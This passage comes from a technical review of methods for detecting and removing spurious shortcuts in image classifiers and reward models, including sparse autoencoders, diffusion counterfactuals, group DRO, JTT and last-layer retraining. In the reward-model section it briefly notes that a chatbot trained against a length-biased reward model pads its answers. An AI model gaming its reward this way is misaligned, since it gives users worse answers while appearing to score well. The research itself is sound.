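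More labels barely improved the results of silencing units. With 200 images from each of the four groups, it reached 58.9% on skin photos with AlexNet, while retraining the final step reached 66.1%. Silencing units is therefore most attractive when labels are scarce. AlexNet is an older and weaker network, and its embeddings may mix bird and background too thoroughly for the autoencoder to separate them.

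Ahsan and colleagues also silenced larger shares of the units, and accuracy on Waterbirds stayed level until they had silenced more than 70%. They take this as a sign that the cue and the core features are well separated. It could also mean that most of the units contributed little to the classifier's answers.

### Whether a cue has units of its own

Other experiments give mixed support to the assumption behind this design. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) silenced units in CLIP, a widely used network trained on captioned images. This improved its performance on CelebA, Waterbirds and photos with misleading words written on them. Silencing units worked best in the middle layers, whereas Ahsan and colleagues used the last layer before the answer. But when the researchers changed the activity of units in CLIP's deeper layers,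 only 10–15% of those units had a strong and specific effect on its answers.

The effects were much weaker in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Blurring the parts of a photo that activated a unit reduced the evidence for the classifier's answer, so the unit had responded to something relevant. But suppressing the unit had little effect and never changed the answer. The classifier evidently had the same information in other units, so removing a few units would not remove a cue spread out like this.

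A faint cue may not get a unit. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) argues that an autoencoder trained only to reconstruct will favour whatever contributes most to the size of the embedding. If the background accounts for 100 units of squared error and a cue for 1, cutting the background's error by 2% reduces the total twice as much as capturing the whole cue. The argument rests on idealised assumptions and doesn't prove that real autoencoders behave this way, but it suggests that this design is better suited to bandages and lakes than to compression traces. The classifier can still amplify a faint signal in its final step, just as logistic regression can amplify a cue that Chroma-VAE has scaled down.

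The method of Ahsan and colleagues passes only the decoded embedding to the final step, so it loses anything the autoencoder fails to capture. SHIFT adds this remainder back. Dropping the remainder prevents shortcut information from leaking through it, but may also remove faint core features.

Researchers also disagree about how to do the editing. In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Barbalau, Paduraru and colleagues (2025) question the usual practice of changing the units' activity and decoding the result, and propose a method that uses only the encoder. In *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026) aim to do without labels for the cue in networks that process both images and language.

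### Choosing between the designs

| | Adversarial lens | Chroma-VAE | Silencing sparse units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for the cue | None | None | As few as 50 images |
| What else one must know | Roughly how much of the image the cue covers | That the cue is simpler than the core feature | Which cue to remove |
| What a person can inspect | Every edit, by comparing the two images | Images decoded from *z*<sub>2</sub> | Images that activate the silenced units |
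| Most likely failure | Large cues, or small core features | Large cues, or a poor autoencoder | Cues that are faint or spread over many units |

Only the lens's changes to each image can be seen directly. A doctor can compare the original with the edited copy and approve the edit if they differ in a hospital's marker, or reject it if they differ in a shadow on the lung. Chroma-VAE's decoded images also show which properties have become random, and Yang and colleagues recommend using them to choose the size of *z*<sub>1</sub>, but a blurred reconstruction can hide the loss of a small detail. People can't interpret an embedding by looking at it, so to inspect the third design they have to look at what activates the silenced units and trust that the other units don't contain the cue.

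The designs also differ in how they affect data without a shortcut. With the lens of Müller and colleagues, accuracy rose by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and fell by 2.8 points on the geese and pelicans, but neither change was clearly more than chance. When Minderer and colleagues added their lens to SimCLR, a self-supervised method whose developers had already carefully chosen blurring and colour changes, accuracy on ImageNet fell below the original 68.9% at every setting of λ. But the average score over 19 other tasks rose from 48.8 to 51.5, so what counted as a shortcut depended on the task.

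Chroma-VAE can lose more useful information when the data has no shortcut. The first-stage classifier still has to predict the label, so it will store the simplest core feature in *z*<sub>1</sub>, which the second stage discards. Pal and colleagues propose keeping the whole code and adding noise during training to the numbers that correlate most with the label. This is safer but can still reduce accuracy. On digits whose colour was random, their method got 68.8% on the same-distribution test, compared with 74.4% for ordinary training.

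If the classifier ignores the labelled cue, silencing sparse units should do little harm, provided that those units represent nothing else, but it may also do no good. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) reports dropping a planned test of sparse autoencoders on Waterbirds because none of its three image networks, DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP, seemed to have learned the link between bird and background. Removing the background units therefore revealed nothing about the autoencoders. It is worth checking that a network relies on the cue before rebuilding anything.

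## Rewriting images and texts with generative models

When the spurious cue is the background, pasting each object onto a random background can rebuild the dataset without an encoder or a decoder, because the background then no longer predicts the label. *Noise or Signal* used such images to test networks, but they can also serve as training data.

As in those tests, the method needs an outline of every object and can't change a cue on the object itself, such as a cook's uniform. If the outline is slightly too large, some of the old background also remains. Around an object 60 pixels high and wide, a rim one pixel thick contains 244 pixels, nearly as many as a 16 × 16 logo.

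### Cut edges as a new cue

Cutting and pasting leaves an edge where the object meets its new surroundings. The edge is harmless if every image has one, as in Waterbirds, because it then doesn't help predict the label. But the edge, like any other trace of editing, can become a cue when only some of the images have it.

Suppose someone wants to balance the 10,000 photos of cooks and mechanics by recolouring uniforms. They copy 4,500 photos of cooks in white and turn the uniforms blue, then copy 4,500 photos of mechanics in blue and turn those uniforms white. All four groups now have 4,750 photos, so colour alone no longer predicts the job. Neither do the traces of recolouring, because half the recoloured photos show cooks. But colour and traces together predict it very well:

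| | White uniform | Blue uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Original photos | 4,750 cooks, 250 mechanics | 250 cooks, 4,750 mechanics |
| Recoloured photos | 4,500 mechanics | 4,500 cooks |

A network that follows colour in the original photos and reverses the rule in the recoloured ones correctly classifies 18,500 of the 19,000 photos, or 97.4%. Before the editing, the colour rule was correct for 95% of photos. On new photos, which nobody has recoloured, the network would follow colour again.

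This new rule is a version of the XOR problem. Networks learn XOR slowly when an easier feature is available, so a network might learn to use the work first. It is safer to make one white and one blue copy of every photo, run both through the same editing program even when one keeps the photo's original colour, and train only on the copies.

### How diffusion editing works

Pasting can't change a person's age, the size of a cell or the angle of an X-ray. Image generators can, and much of the recent work uses diffusion models. To train one, a program mixes random noise into real images:

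noisy image = √*a* × image + √(1 − *a*) × noise

A network then learns to predict the noise. The value of *a* runs from 1 (no noise) to 0 (nothing but noise). At *a* = 0.64, for example, the mixture is 0.8 times the image plus 0.6 times the noise. To generate a new image, the trained model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Editing starts from an existing image instead:

1. Add enough noise to hide the details that may need to change.
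2. Remove the noise step by step while steering the result towards the desired change.
3. Copy back the original pixels wherever the edit didn't need to change them.

The model can barely alter the image if too little noise is added, but may return a picture of a different person if too much is added. Some editing methods avoid this trade-off by calculating the noise from which the model would regenerate the original image, then running the model from that noise with one factor changed, such as the patient's age.

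A classifier can also do the steering. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an editor called SCE, which looks for a small, realistic change that changes a classifier's answer. At each step, SCE calculates which pixel changes would weaken the current answer, then passes this signal through the diffusion model, which suppresses unrealistic changes.

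The result could still be an adversarial example that exploits a quirk of one classifier. SCE therefore guides its edits with a second network, trained to imitate the classifier but respond more smoothly to changes. SCE also blocks edits it has already made to the same image. If its first edit removed a bow tie, the next has to change something else, such as a hat.

### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

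An edited image can reveal what a classifier responds to, but not whether that feature belongs to the task. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, add a teacher who makes this judgement. Their method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), has four steps:

1. Edit each training image until the classifier changes its answer.
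2. Show the teacher the original and the edited image, and ask whether the core feature has changed.
3. If it hasn't, add the edited image to the training data with its old label.
4. Retrain the classifier and start again.

Suppose a classifier recognises cooks by their white uniforms. The editor turns a uniform blue, and the classifier's answer changes to "mechanic". The teacher judges that the person is still cooking, so the method adds the edited photo to the training data with the label "cook". This fills small and even empty groups without anyone having to name the cue in advance. If the classifier relied on the activity instead, the editor would have to replace the frying pan with a wrench to change the answer, and the teacher would judge that the core feature had changed. The text of the 2025 paper describes adding such an image to the training data with the new label, but the paper's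 algorithm leaves it out, as do the later versions of the method.

Ordinary validation images contain the same shortcut, so Bender and colleagues choose the best round by the share of edits that, according to the teacher, change the core feature.

They tested CFKD on five tasks. The table gives the average group accuracy, which is the unweighted mean of the accuracies on the four groups. The other methods mostly adjust the classifier using group labels.

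| Task | Spurious cue | Original classifier | Best other method | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 51.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | Copyright tag | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Tumour in tissue | Hospital | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Stage of a follicle | Size of the follicle | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

The last task is the only one in which the researchers did not alter the link between cue and label. Follicles are structures in the ovary that contain egg cells, and the images came from a study of whether chemicals harm the ovaries of rats. Biologists recognise a growing follicle by the layers of cells around the egg, but growing follicles are also usually larger, and size alone gives the right label for 82% of the 1,507 images. Before CFKD, the editor changed the classifier's answers by changing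 the follicle's size, but afterwards it had to change the cells around the egg.

Bender and colleagues argue that the comparison put CFKD at a disadvantage because the other methods had perfect group labels. But in most of the experiments, CFKD's teacher was an oracle, a network trained on additional data without the artificial correlation. Someone who had such a network could use it directly, as with a selector that ignores the cue. CFKD's scores in the table are therefore probably better than a user without an oracle should expect.

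A smaller experiment compared teachers on the squares, with a weaker link between cue and label. A person, an oracle and a program that checked whether the edit fell on the square all improved the classifier after one round, and the oracle improved it most. A teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier to chance performance.

Bender and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the teacher's knowledge, not the extra images. Their test with a random teacher is weak evidence for this, because it also let wrongly labelled images into the training data. A better control adds random variations made by the same diffusion model, without steering or a teacher. This raised accuracy from 51.1% to 54.9% on the squares task and from 51.3% to 63.1% on the smiling task, but had no effect on the other three tasks.

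How well the method works also depends on the editor. On the tissue images, three older editors left the accuracy at 48–55%, no better than the original classifier's, while SCE raised it to 78.7%.

### Faster edits and fewer decisions

SCE needs about 50 seconds per image on a powerful graphics processor, which makes it impractical for large datasets. In January 2026, Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, replaced its step-by-step search with a single calculation. Their editor, DiDAE, uses a pretrained encoder such as CLIP to turn the image into an embedding *z*, then changes one feature:

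*z*′ = *z* + (*c*′ − *c*) *v*

Here *v* is the direction that represents the feature, *c* is the feature's current value in the image, and *c*′ is its new value. A diffusion model turns *z*′ back into an image, starting from noise that preserves the original's other details. The directions can come from labelled attributes or from an unsupervised method such as a sparse autoencoder.

DiDAE made about 64 edits per second on the squares, roughly 3,200 times as many as SCE. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) later extended DiDAE with a more accurate way of reconstructing the original image. The paper also limited *c*′ to the range of values found in real images, because larger changes produced unrealistic pictures.

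DiDAE is faster than SCE but can correct a classifier less well. On the squares, the extended DiDAE removed 77% of the classifier's error in average group accuracy, while SCE removed 91%. For blond hair, DiDAE removed more of the error than SCE, 36% against 23%, although the SCE figure comes from a single run.

DiDAE also reduces the teacher's work. Because each direction represents the same feature in every image, the teacher can look at a page of examples and judge the direction once. For 20 directions, five classifiers and 100 edits per direction, the teacher makes 20 decisions instead of 10,000. On the squares, this worked as well as judging every edit. For blond hair, the share of error removed fell from 33% to 21%, because the directions were less cleanly separated and each decision applied to all of a direction's edits, good and bad.

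### Railway tracks and freight cars

Researchers can also use a fast editor to search for cues that nobody suspects. Bender and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars in ImageNet photos. From the 6,144 features of an existing sparse autoencoder for CLIP, they picked those that best predicted the classifier's output. They then edited photos along each feature's direction and counted the edits that changed both the classifier's output and the intended feature, as measured by CLIP's embedding of the edited image.

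The feature with the most successful edits changed the body of the car, which the classifier should use. The next two features were railway tracks and graffiti. Other researchers had already reported graffiti as a shortcut for "freight car", but the railway track shortcut was new. The edited images also showed that the track feature was more specific than its name. It represented a view straight down a receding track, often with no car in it, and the classifier labeled such an empty track a freight car.

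One round of CFKD on the tracks raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because the test set had only 28 freight cars and 17 passenger cars with tracks. Classifying one more freight car with tracks correctly would raise the average by 0.9 points, which is more than the gain. The first author also acted as the teacher, and many of the edits recomposed the scene instead of just adding tracks.

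The results were clearer when the researchers planted a cue by selecting training photos in which fireboats appeared with a jet of water and lifeboats without one. The water jet came first in the ranking, and correcting it and two other features raised average group accuracy from 95.5% to 98.1%. Nearly all the improvement was in photos without a jet, as one would expect if the classifier had relied on the jet.

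The same experiment shows why the checks are necessary. When the researchers calculated the effect from the embeddings alone, a feature automatically named "hertfordshire" seemed to change the answer in 309 cases. Only four of these edits passed both checks after decoding, compared with 92 of 444 for the water jet.

### Changing the view of a chest X-ray

An edit to a medical image has to change the cue without disturbing the signs of disease. Xing, Rasal and colleagues tested this in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (September 2026), using the X-ray view as the cue. In a PA view, the rays pass through the patient from back to front, usually with the patient standing. In an AP view, they pass from front to back, often because the patient is too ill to stand. The classifier had to detect fluid around the lungs.

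Xing and colleagues built ten training sets that varied in how strongly view was linked to disease. In the least biased set, 9.9% of the AP scans and 17.9% of the PA scans showed fluid, compared with 0.6% and 81.0% in the most biased. They trained classifiers on each set, changed the view of every test image and counted how often the prediction changed. This rate rose from 11% for the least biased set to 47% for the most biased. Mirroring or slightly shifting the images produced no such rise, so the classifiers were responding to the view rather than to any alteration.

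Over the same ten sets, the AUC on real images fell as the bias grew, but stayed between 0.72 and 0.84. The drop could alert someone to a problem, but not reveal its cause. It might not appear at all on a test set drawn from the same distribution as the training data. In the most biased training set, ranking the scans by view alone gives an AUC of 0.96. The classifiers scored far lower on the real images, so the link between view and disease was probably weaker there.

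In a separate experiment, Xing and colleagues added edited copies with the opposite view to the training data and compared this with two simpler remedies. The table shows how often the classifier's answer changed when they changed the view of a test image:

| Training data | Least biased | Moderately biased | Most biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images only | 7.0% | 25.3% | 59.3% |
| Rare combinations duplicated | 21.4% | 30.7% | 46.8% |
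| Random crops, rotations and colour changes | 8.8% | 26.3% | 65.5% |
| Edited images added | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.5% |

The rate stayed close to its unbiased level with the edited images. The 59.3% for the untreated classifier is compatible with the 47% in the earlier experiment, because the standard deviation between its five training runs was about 20 percentage points.

The classifiers learned to ignore the view in edited images, but this did not make them noticeably better at finding fluid in real ones. At the strongest bias, using the edited images raised the AUC from 0.531 to 0.683 on images with the view changed, but only from 0.703 to 0.712 on real images.

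One possible reason is that the edits also altered the disease. After the editor changed the view, a separate classifier's output matched the original label for fluid in only 73% of the images. Some of the mismatches are the classifier's own errors, but a network trained on edits that blur the disease would learn less about it. Another possibility is that the networks learned to ignore the view as it appears in edited images more than as it appears in real ones. Xing and colleagues tried to rule this out by using differently trained versions of the editor for training and testing, but the two versions may leave similar traces.

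### Rewriting answers for reward models

In text, a cue may be a single word, such as "never" in sentence pairs, or a property of the whole text, such as its length or style. Deleting words worked for the pronouns in Bias in Bios, but it doesn't work for a cue like length, so a language model can rewrite the text instead.

Researchers use this approach for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers as people would. Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers to the same question, of which people preferred one. The model gives answers A and B the scores *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>, and the probability that people prefer A is

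P(A preferred) = σ(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>)

A lead of 2 points, for instance, means a probability of 88%. If people preferred longer answers for being more complete, the reward model may learn to reward length itself. A chatbot trained to get high scores will then pad its answers.

To check for this, a researcher could ask a language model to change only the length of each answer and compare the scores before and after. But language models also fix typos and tidy the formatting, even when told to change nothing else. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) solves this by having the model change the attribute, then change it back, and comparing the two rewrites. The model has rewritten both versions, so its unintended changes should cancel out.

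Reber and colleagues tested this with an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to 30% of the words, but only in reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. From these two scores, starting with a vowel would appear to lower the score by 2 points. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to start with a vowel, the score was still −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an estimated effect of zero. Over the whole set of reviews, the estimate from the double rewrite stayed close to zero as they added more typos, while the estimates from a single rewrite and from simple averages became increasingly wrong.

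The proof that RATE works assumes that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add to the score separately from the attribute under study. The first assumption may fail when the attribute is length. Facts that disappear when a model shortens an answer may not return when it lengthens the answer again, so for long answers RATE may partly measure the effect of padding.

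For several leading reward models, RATE estimated a much smaller effect of length than a simple comparison of long and short answers did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' well-known preference for length may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. One of the models was designed to correct biases in another, including its preference for length. According to RATE's estimates, the correction was less effective than it had seemed, and may have introduced a penalty for complex answers. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

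Another precaution is to reject bad rewrites. *DynaCF* (2026) describes a program that tests for a length shortcut by shortening preferred answers that are much longer than the rejected ones. It discards rewrites that share too few words with the original and, for some subjects, rewrites that change the numbers. If no rewrite passes, the program treats the pair of answers as free of shortcuts, so it doesn't correct shortcuts in answers that are hard to rewrite.

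### Changing the quality and keeping the cue

All these methods require someone to suspect a cue or recognise it in an edited example. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by editing the core features instead. For the cooks and mechanics, this would mean changing the work and the label but keeping the white uniform, so the uniform can't explain why the original and edited photos have different labels.

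The Crome method uses a language model to identify the qualities that matter for an answer, such as accuracy and relevance. The model then makes good answers worse in one of these qualities and weak answers better. Each rewrite and its original form a new training pair. If the model improves about as many answers as it worsens, traces of its rewriting don't indicate which answer in a pair is better.

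An improved answer may also be longer, however, so these pairs could still teach the reward model to favour length. Crome therefore adds pairs in which both answers accompany an unrelated question. Neither answers it, so the label is a tie, and the loss is

−½ [ln σ(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>) + ln σ(*r*<sub>B</sub> − *r*<sub>A</sub>)]

This is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2 points. It therefore penalizes a model that rewards length or neat formatting regardless of the question.

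Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome on RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs. These are the accuracies for a reward model built on Gemma-2-9B that compares two answers directly. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs.

| | Average | Safety | Reasoning | Difficult chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.2% | 77.5% | 85.9% | 63.6% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 74.7% | 87.3% | 71.1% |
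| Crome | 87.8% | 87.1% | 94.4% | 72.3% |

Crome had the best average with all three base models tested, though RRM did better on difficult chat in about half of the comparisons. Part of the gain could come from the knowledge of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the much more capable model that wrote the new answers. When the weaker Gemma-3-27B wrote them instead, Crome's average was 85.2%, still higher than RRM's.

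The researchers tested for reliance on surface features using versions of the benchmark altered with paraphrases, odd punctuation or irrelevant text. Crome beat the other methods on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration, but its accuracy was still about 20% lower than on the original benchmark, compared with 21.5% lower for RRM. The reward model judged answers better overall but was only slightly less sensitive to their wording.

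Developers can also combine the two approaches by finding a reward model's biases and then writing training examples that counter them. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses a language model to describe superficial features that seem to raise a reward model's scores. A rewriter adds one of these features to rejected answers while trying to keep their quality the same, and the reward model trains on the new pairs until it scores the better answer higher despite the added feature. Because only the rejected answers are rewritten, the reward model could also lower its loss by penalising traces of the rewriter. Passing the preferred answers through the same rewriter, with instructions to leave the feature out, would make those traces less useful as a cue.

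## Correcting the model and leaving the data as it is

Rebuilding a dataset requires an editor, a decoder or a language model, and any of them can damage the core feature or leave traces. Researchers can instead keep the biased data and change how the network learns from them, or repair the network after training. This usually takes fewer resources, but most of these methods require examples that break the link between cue and label.

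### Weighting the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, to which a small group contributes little. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min<sub>θ</sub> max<sub>*g*</sub> *L*<sub>*g*</sub>(θ)

Here θ stands for the network's weights and *L*<sub>*g*</sub> is the average loss on group *g*. In the photos of cooks and mechanics, the predictor with the lowest overall average loss, 0.119, has an average loss of 0.04 on people in the usual colour and 1.54 on the others. Group DRO would choose a predictor that ignores colour, which has a higher overall average loss because its loss is 0.325 in all four groups.

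Sagawa and colleagues give each group a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and repeat three steps:

1. Draw an example and raise its group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss.
2. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
3. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on this example, in proportion to its group's weight.

With the usual training settings, this didn't work reliably. A large network can memorise the 56 waterbirds on land, and then even the worst group has almost no training loss left to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues prevented memorisation with a much stronger penalty on large weights (10,000 times the default for Waterbirds) or by stopping training early. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images:

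| | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

A network that can't memorise has to get some training examples wrong. Ordinary training sacrifices the smallest group, while group DRO does not.

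Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test images. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues added *C*/√*n*<sub>*g*</sub> to each group's loss, where *n*<sub>*g*</sub> is the group's size and *C* is a constant. With *C* = 2, the best value for Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land but only 0.03 for the roughly 3,500 landbirds on land. Combined with the strong penalty, the added term raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

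A simpler method is to draw examples from every group equally often. After similar tuning, this came within 3.4 points of group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and within 5.6 points on CelebA. On MNLI's sentence pairs, it reached only 64.8%, below ordinary training (66.4%) and far below group DRO (77.7%). Both methods need a group label for every training example.

### Training twice

Just Train Twice (JTT) uses a guess in place of the group labels. It trains a weak network, then trains a new network with extra weight on the training examples that the first one got wrong. Such methods assume that the misclassified examples are the ones without the spurious cue, as Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) point out in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*.

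A network that tells cooks from mechanics by uniform colour would misclassify exactly the 500 people who wear the uniform less common for their job. Counting each of them 19 times would give them the same total weight as the other 9,500, so colour would no longer predict the job.

Pal and colleagues tested JTT on red and green digits. When colour matched the label in 90% of the training images, JTT raised accuracy on the shifted test from 27.3% to 61.2%. When colour always matched, the first network made no useful errors and accuracy was 0%, the same as with ordinary training. When colour was random, JTT lowered accuracy from 73.8% to 56.3%. A quarter of the labels in this dataset contradict the digit's shape, so the first network's errors were probably mostly wrong labels, which the second network then learned too well.

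JTT did better on photos, where the network was pretrained and the cue did not match the label in some training images. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA.

### Dropping a few examples

*Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* (ICLR 2025) proposes removing examples instead of reweighting them. The paper reports that networks learn a spurious correlation mainly from a handful of the examples that contain the cue. Its method finds and removes small subsets that include these examples, without labels for the cue or knowledge of what it is.

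A calculation shows how so few examples could matter. In 950 of the 10,000 photos of cooks and mechanics, colour indicates the right job and the work indicates the wrong one. In 450 photos it is the other way round. Because 950 is more than 450, the best predictor follows colour when the two disagree. Removing 501 of the 950 photos, about 5% of the data, would make it follow the work. Removing 5% at random would leave it following colour. The benefit therefore depends on finding the right examples, which is easy here only because both features are known. If colour matched the job in every photo, removing photos would not break the match.

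Examples that contain a shortcut probably have to be removed before training. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) tested two ways of making a trained network forget examples with a planted cue. One was to continue training without those examples for as long as the original training had lasted. Afterward, the network relied on the cue about as much as before on all three datasets.

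### Making the classifier less sensitive

SITAR, the method of Pal and colleagues that adds noise to a latent code, leaves every example in place. It calculates the correlation *v*<sub>*j*</sub> between each number *z*<sub>*j*</sub> in the code and the label, ignoring the sign, and changes the number to

*z*<sub>*j*</sub>′ = *z*<sub>*j*</sub> + α *v*<sub>*j*</sub> *e*<sub>*j*</sub>

where *e*<sub>*j*</sub> is random noise from a standard bell curve and α sets the overall strength. The classifier *f* then minimises

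log loss on *z*′ + λ ‖*f*(*z*) − *f*(*z*′)‖²

The second term penalises any change in the output caused by the noise. Pal and colleagues show that when the noise is small, this amounts to a penalty on the classifier's sensitivity to each number, weighted by *v*<sub>*j*</sub>².

SITAR assumes that the cue correlates more strongly with the label than the core feature does. This held for the coloured digits, where the number with the highest correlation, 0.72, controlled colour. Adding equal noise to every number didn't help, and neither did SITAR when the autoencoder had failed to separate colour from shape. For the cooks and mechanics, the correlation with the job is 0.90 for colour and 0.80 for the work. If the code had one number for each, SITAR would add 89% as much noise to the number for the work as to the one for colour.

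The method's main advantage is that it can work when the training data contains no exceptions to the cue. On the digits, accuracy on the shifted test was about 70% even when colour always matched the label in training. On CelebA photos without exceptions, worst-group accuracy was 58.9%, compared with 27.5% for ordinary training. The gain on Waterbirds without exceptions was smaller, from 23.9% to 31.0%. SITAR reached 87.3% on Waterbirds with a pretrained network, but that training data included exceptions, and JTT did almost as well.

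### Retraining only the last layer

A network may have learned the core feature but given it too little weight in its final step. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), introduced in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), corrects only this step:

1. Train the network on all the data in the ordinary way.
2. Collect a much smaller set in which every group is the same size.
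3. Freeze everything except the last layer, and retrain that layer on the balanced set.

If the second-to-last layer had one number for colour and one for work, ordinary training would give them weights of about 2.94 and 2.20. On a balanced set, the colour weight would fall to about zero and the work weight would stay the same.

Le and colleagues examined what DFR changes inside a network. For each unit in the layer before the last, they measured how much of its heat map fell on the spurious cue, then averaged the results. These are the figures for ResNet-18:

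| | Worst-group accuracy before | After | Heat map on cue before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin photos with coloured patches | 37% | 71% | 40% | 39% |
| Waterbirds | 46% | 82% | 45% | 42% |

DFR greatly improved the answers by combining the units in a better way, but the units that remained in use responded to the cue about as much as before. A new last layer trained on biased data could therefore learn the shortcut again.

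DFR would also fail if the network had barely learned the core feature. Le and colleagues warn that this is hard to notice, because the network can score well using the cue alone. A related problem is that a network may detect an important feature in an early layer and discard it before the last. To address this, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, retrained the classifier on features selected from all layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard datasets.

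### Where in the network a shortcut sits

If a single layer caused a shortcut, repairing that layer would be enough. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tested whether shortcuts are localized this way in four types of network, each divided into six blocks of layers. They trained two copies of a network in parallel, one on clean data and one on data with a cue. The copies shared some blocks, which allowed them to measure how much of the extra error on clean test images came from each part of the network.

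No single block accounted for all of the shortcut learning. Early and middle blocks mostly encoded the cue, and later ones mostly lost the core feature. Which blocks were responsible also depended on the cue and the type of network. In a small vision transformer, the second and third blocks did most of the encoding when the cue was a digit stamped in the corner of the image, and the fifth did when the cue was gender in CelebA.

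The results partly support DFR. When the cue matched the label in more than 99% of the training images, using clean data only for the last layer removed 67–88% of the extra error. For ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, the error would fall from 18.2% to about 7%, compared with 2.1% for a network trained entirely on clean data. DFR would probably achieve less, because the last layer in this experiment had a full-sized clean dataset and trained alongside the other layers.

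The reverse experiment supports cleaning the data. When the earlier blocks learned from clean data and only the last layer from biased data, almost none of the extra error remained on Waterbirds or the stamped digits, and up to 18% remained on CelebA.

Tsoy and Konstantinov also retrained networks after changing the size of the adjustments at each step, or the strength of weight decay, in one or two blocks at a time. In another experiment, they froze all but one block. Their measurements partly predicted how well freezing blocks or changing the size of the adjustments would work, but not the effect of changing weight decay. They conclude that such repairs should be designed for the particular dataset and type of network.

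Cutting connections throughout a network has a similar problem. When Le and colleagues removed the connections that carried information about coloured patches, accuracy on malignant growths without patches fell from 57% to 49%, evidently because some of those connections had also helped to recognise cancer.

### A comparison on small datasets

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five methods under difficult conditions. They included group DRO, DFR and counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which adds edited images checked by a teacher. The other two methods start by finding a direction *v* in the network's internal values that represents the cue. P-ClArC moves every image to the same position along this direction:

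*a*′ = *a* − *v* (*v* · (*a* − *m*))

Here *a* is the list of internal values for an image, *m* is their average over images without the cue, and *v* has length 1. RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty on how much its output changes as *a* moves along *v*, instead of editing *a* directly.

Delzer and Bender used the five tasks on which Bender and colleagues had tested CFKD: squares, smiling, blond hair, tumours and follicles. For each of the first four, they made two datasets of 1,000 images. In one, the cue matched the label in 98% of the images in each class. In the other, each value of the cue appeared in half the images of one class, while almost all images of the other class had the same value. The smallest groups had eight training images and two validation images, which are held back for choosing between models and settings. Delzer and Bender left the follicle dataset unchanged,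 with 93 training images in its smallest group.

All the methods started from the same biased ResNet-18 networks, and all except CFKD received correct group labels. The table averages the results over the nine datasets. The last column shows how often each method had the highest average group accuracy.

| Method | Average group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Best on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 22.3% | – |
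| DFR | 68.8% | 35.8% | 1 dataset |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% | 0 |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% | 0 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% | 2 datasets |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% | 6 datasets |

CFKD came first overall, but on one of the tumour datasets it left average group accuracy at 75.4% and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. DFR did best on that dataset, with an average group accuracy of 81.8%. Delzer and Bender couldn't explain CFKD's failure, because it takes an expert to judge whether an edited tissue image is realistic.

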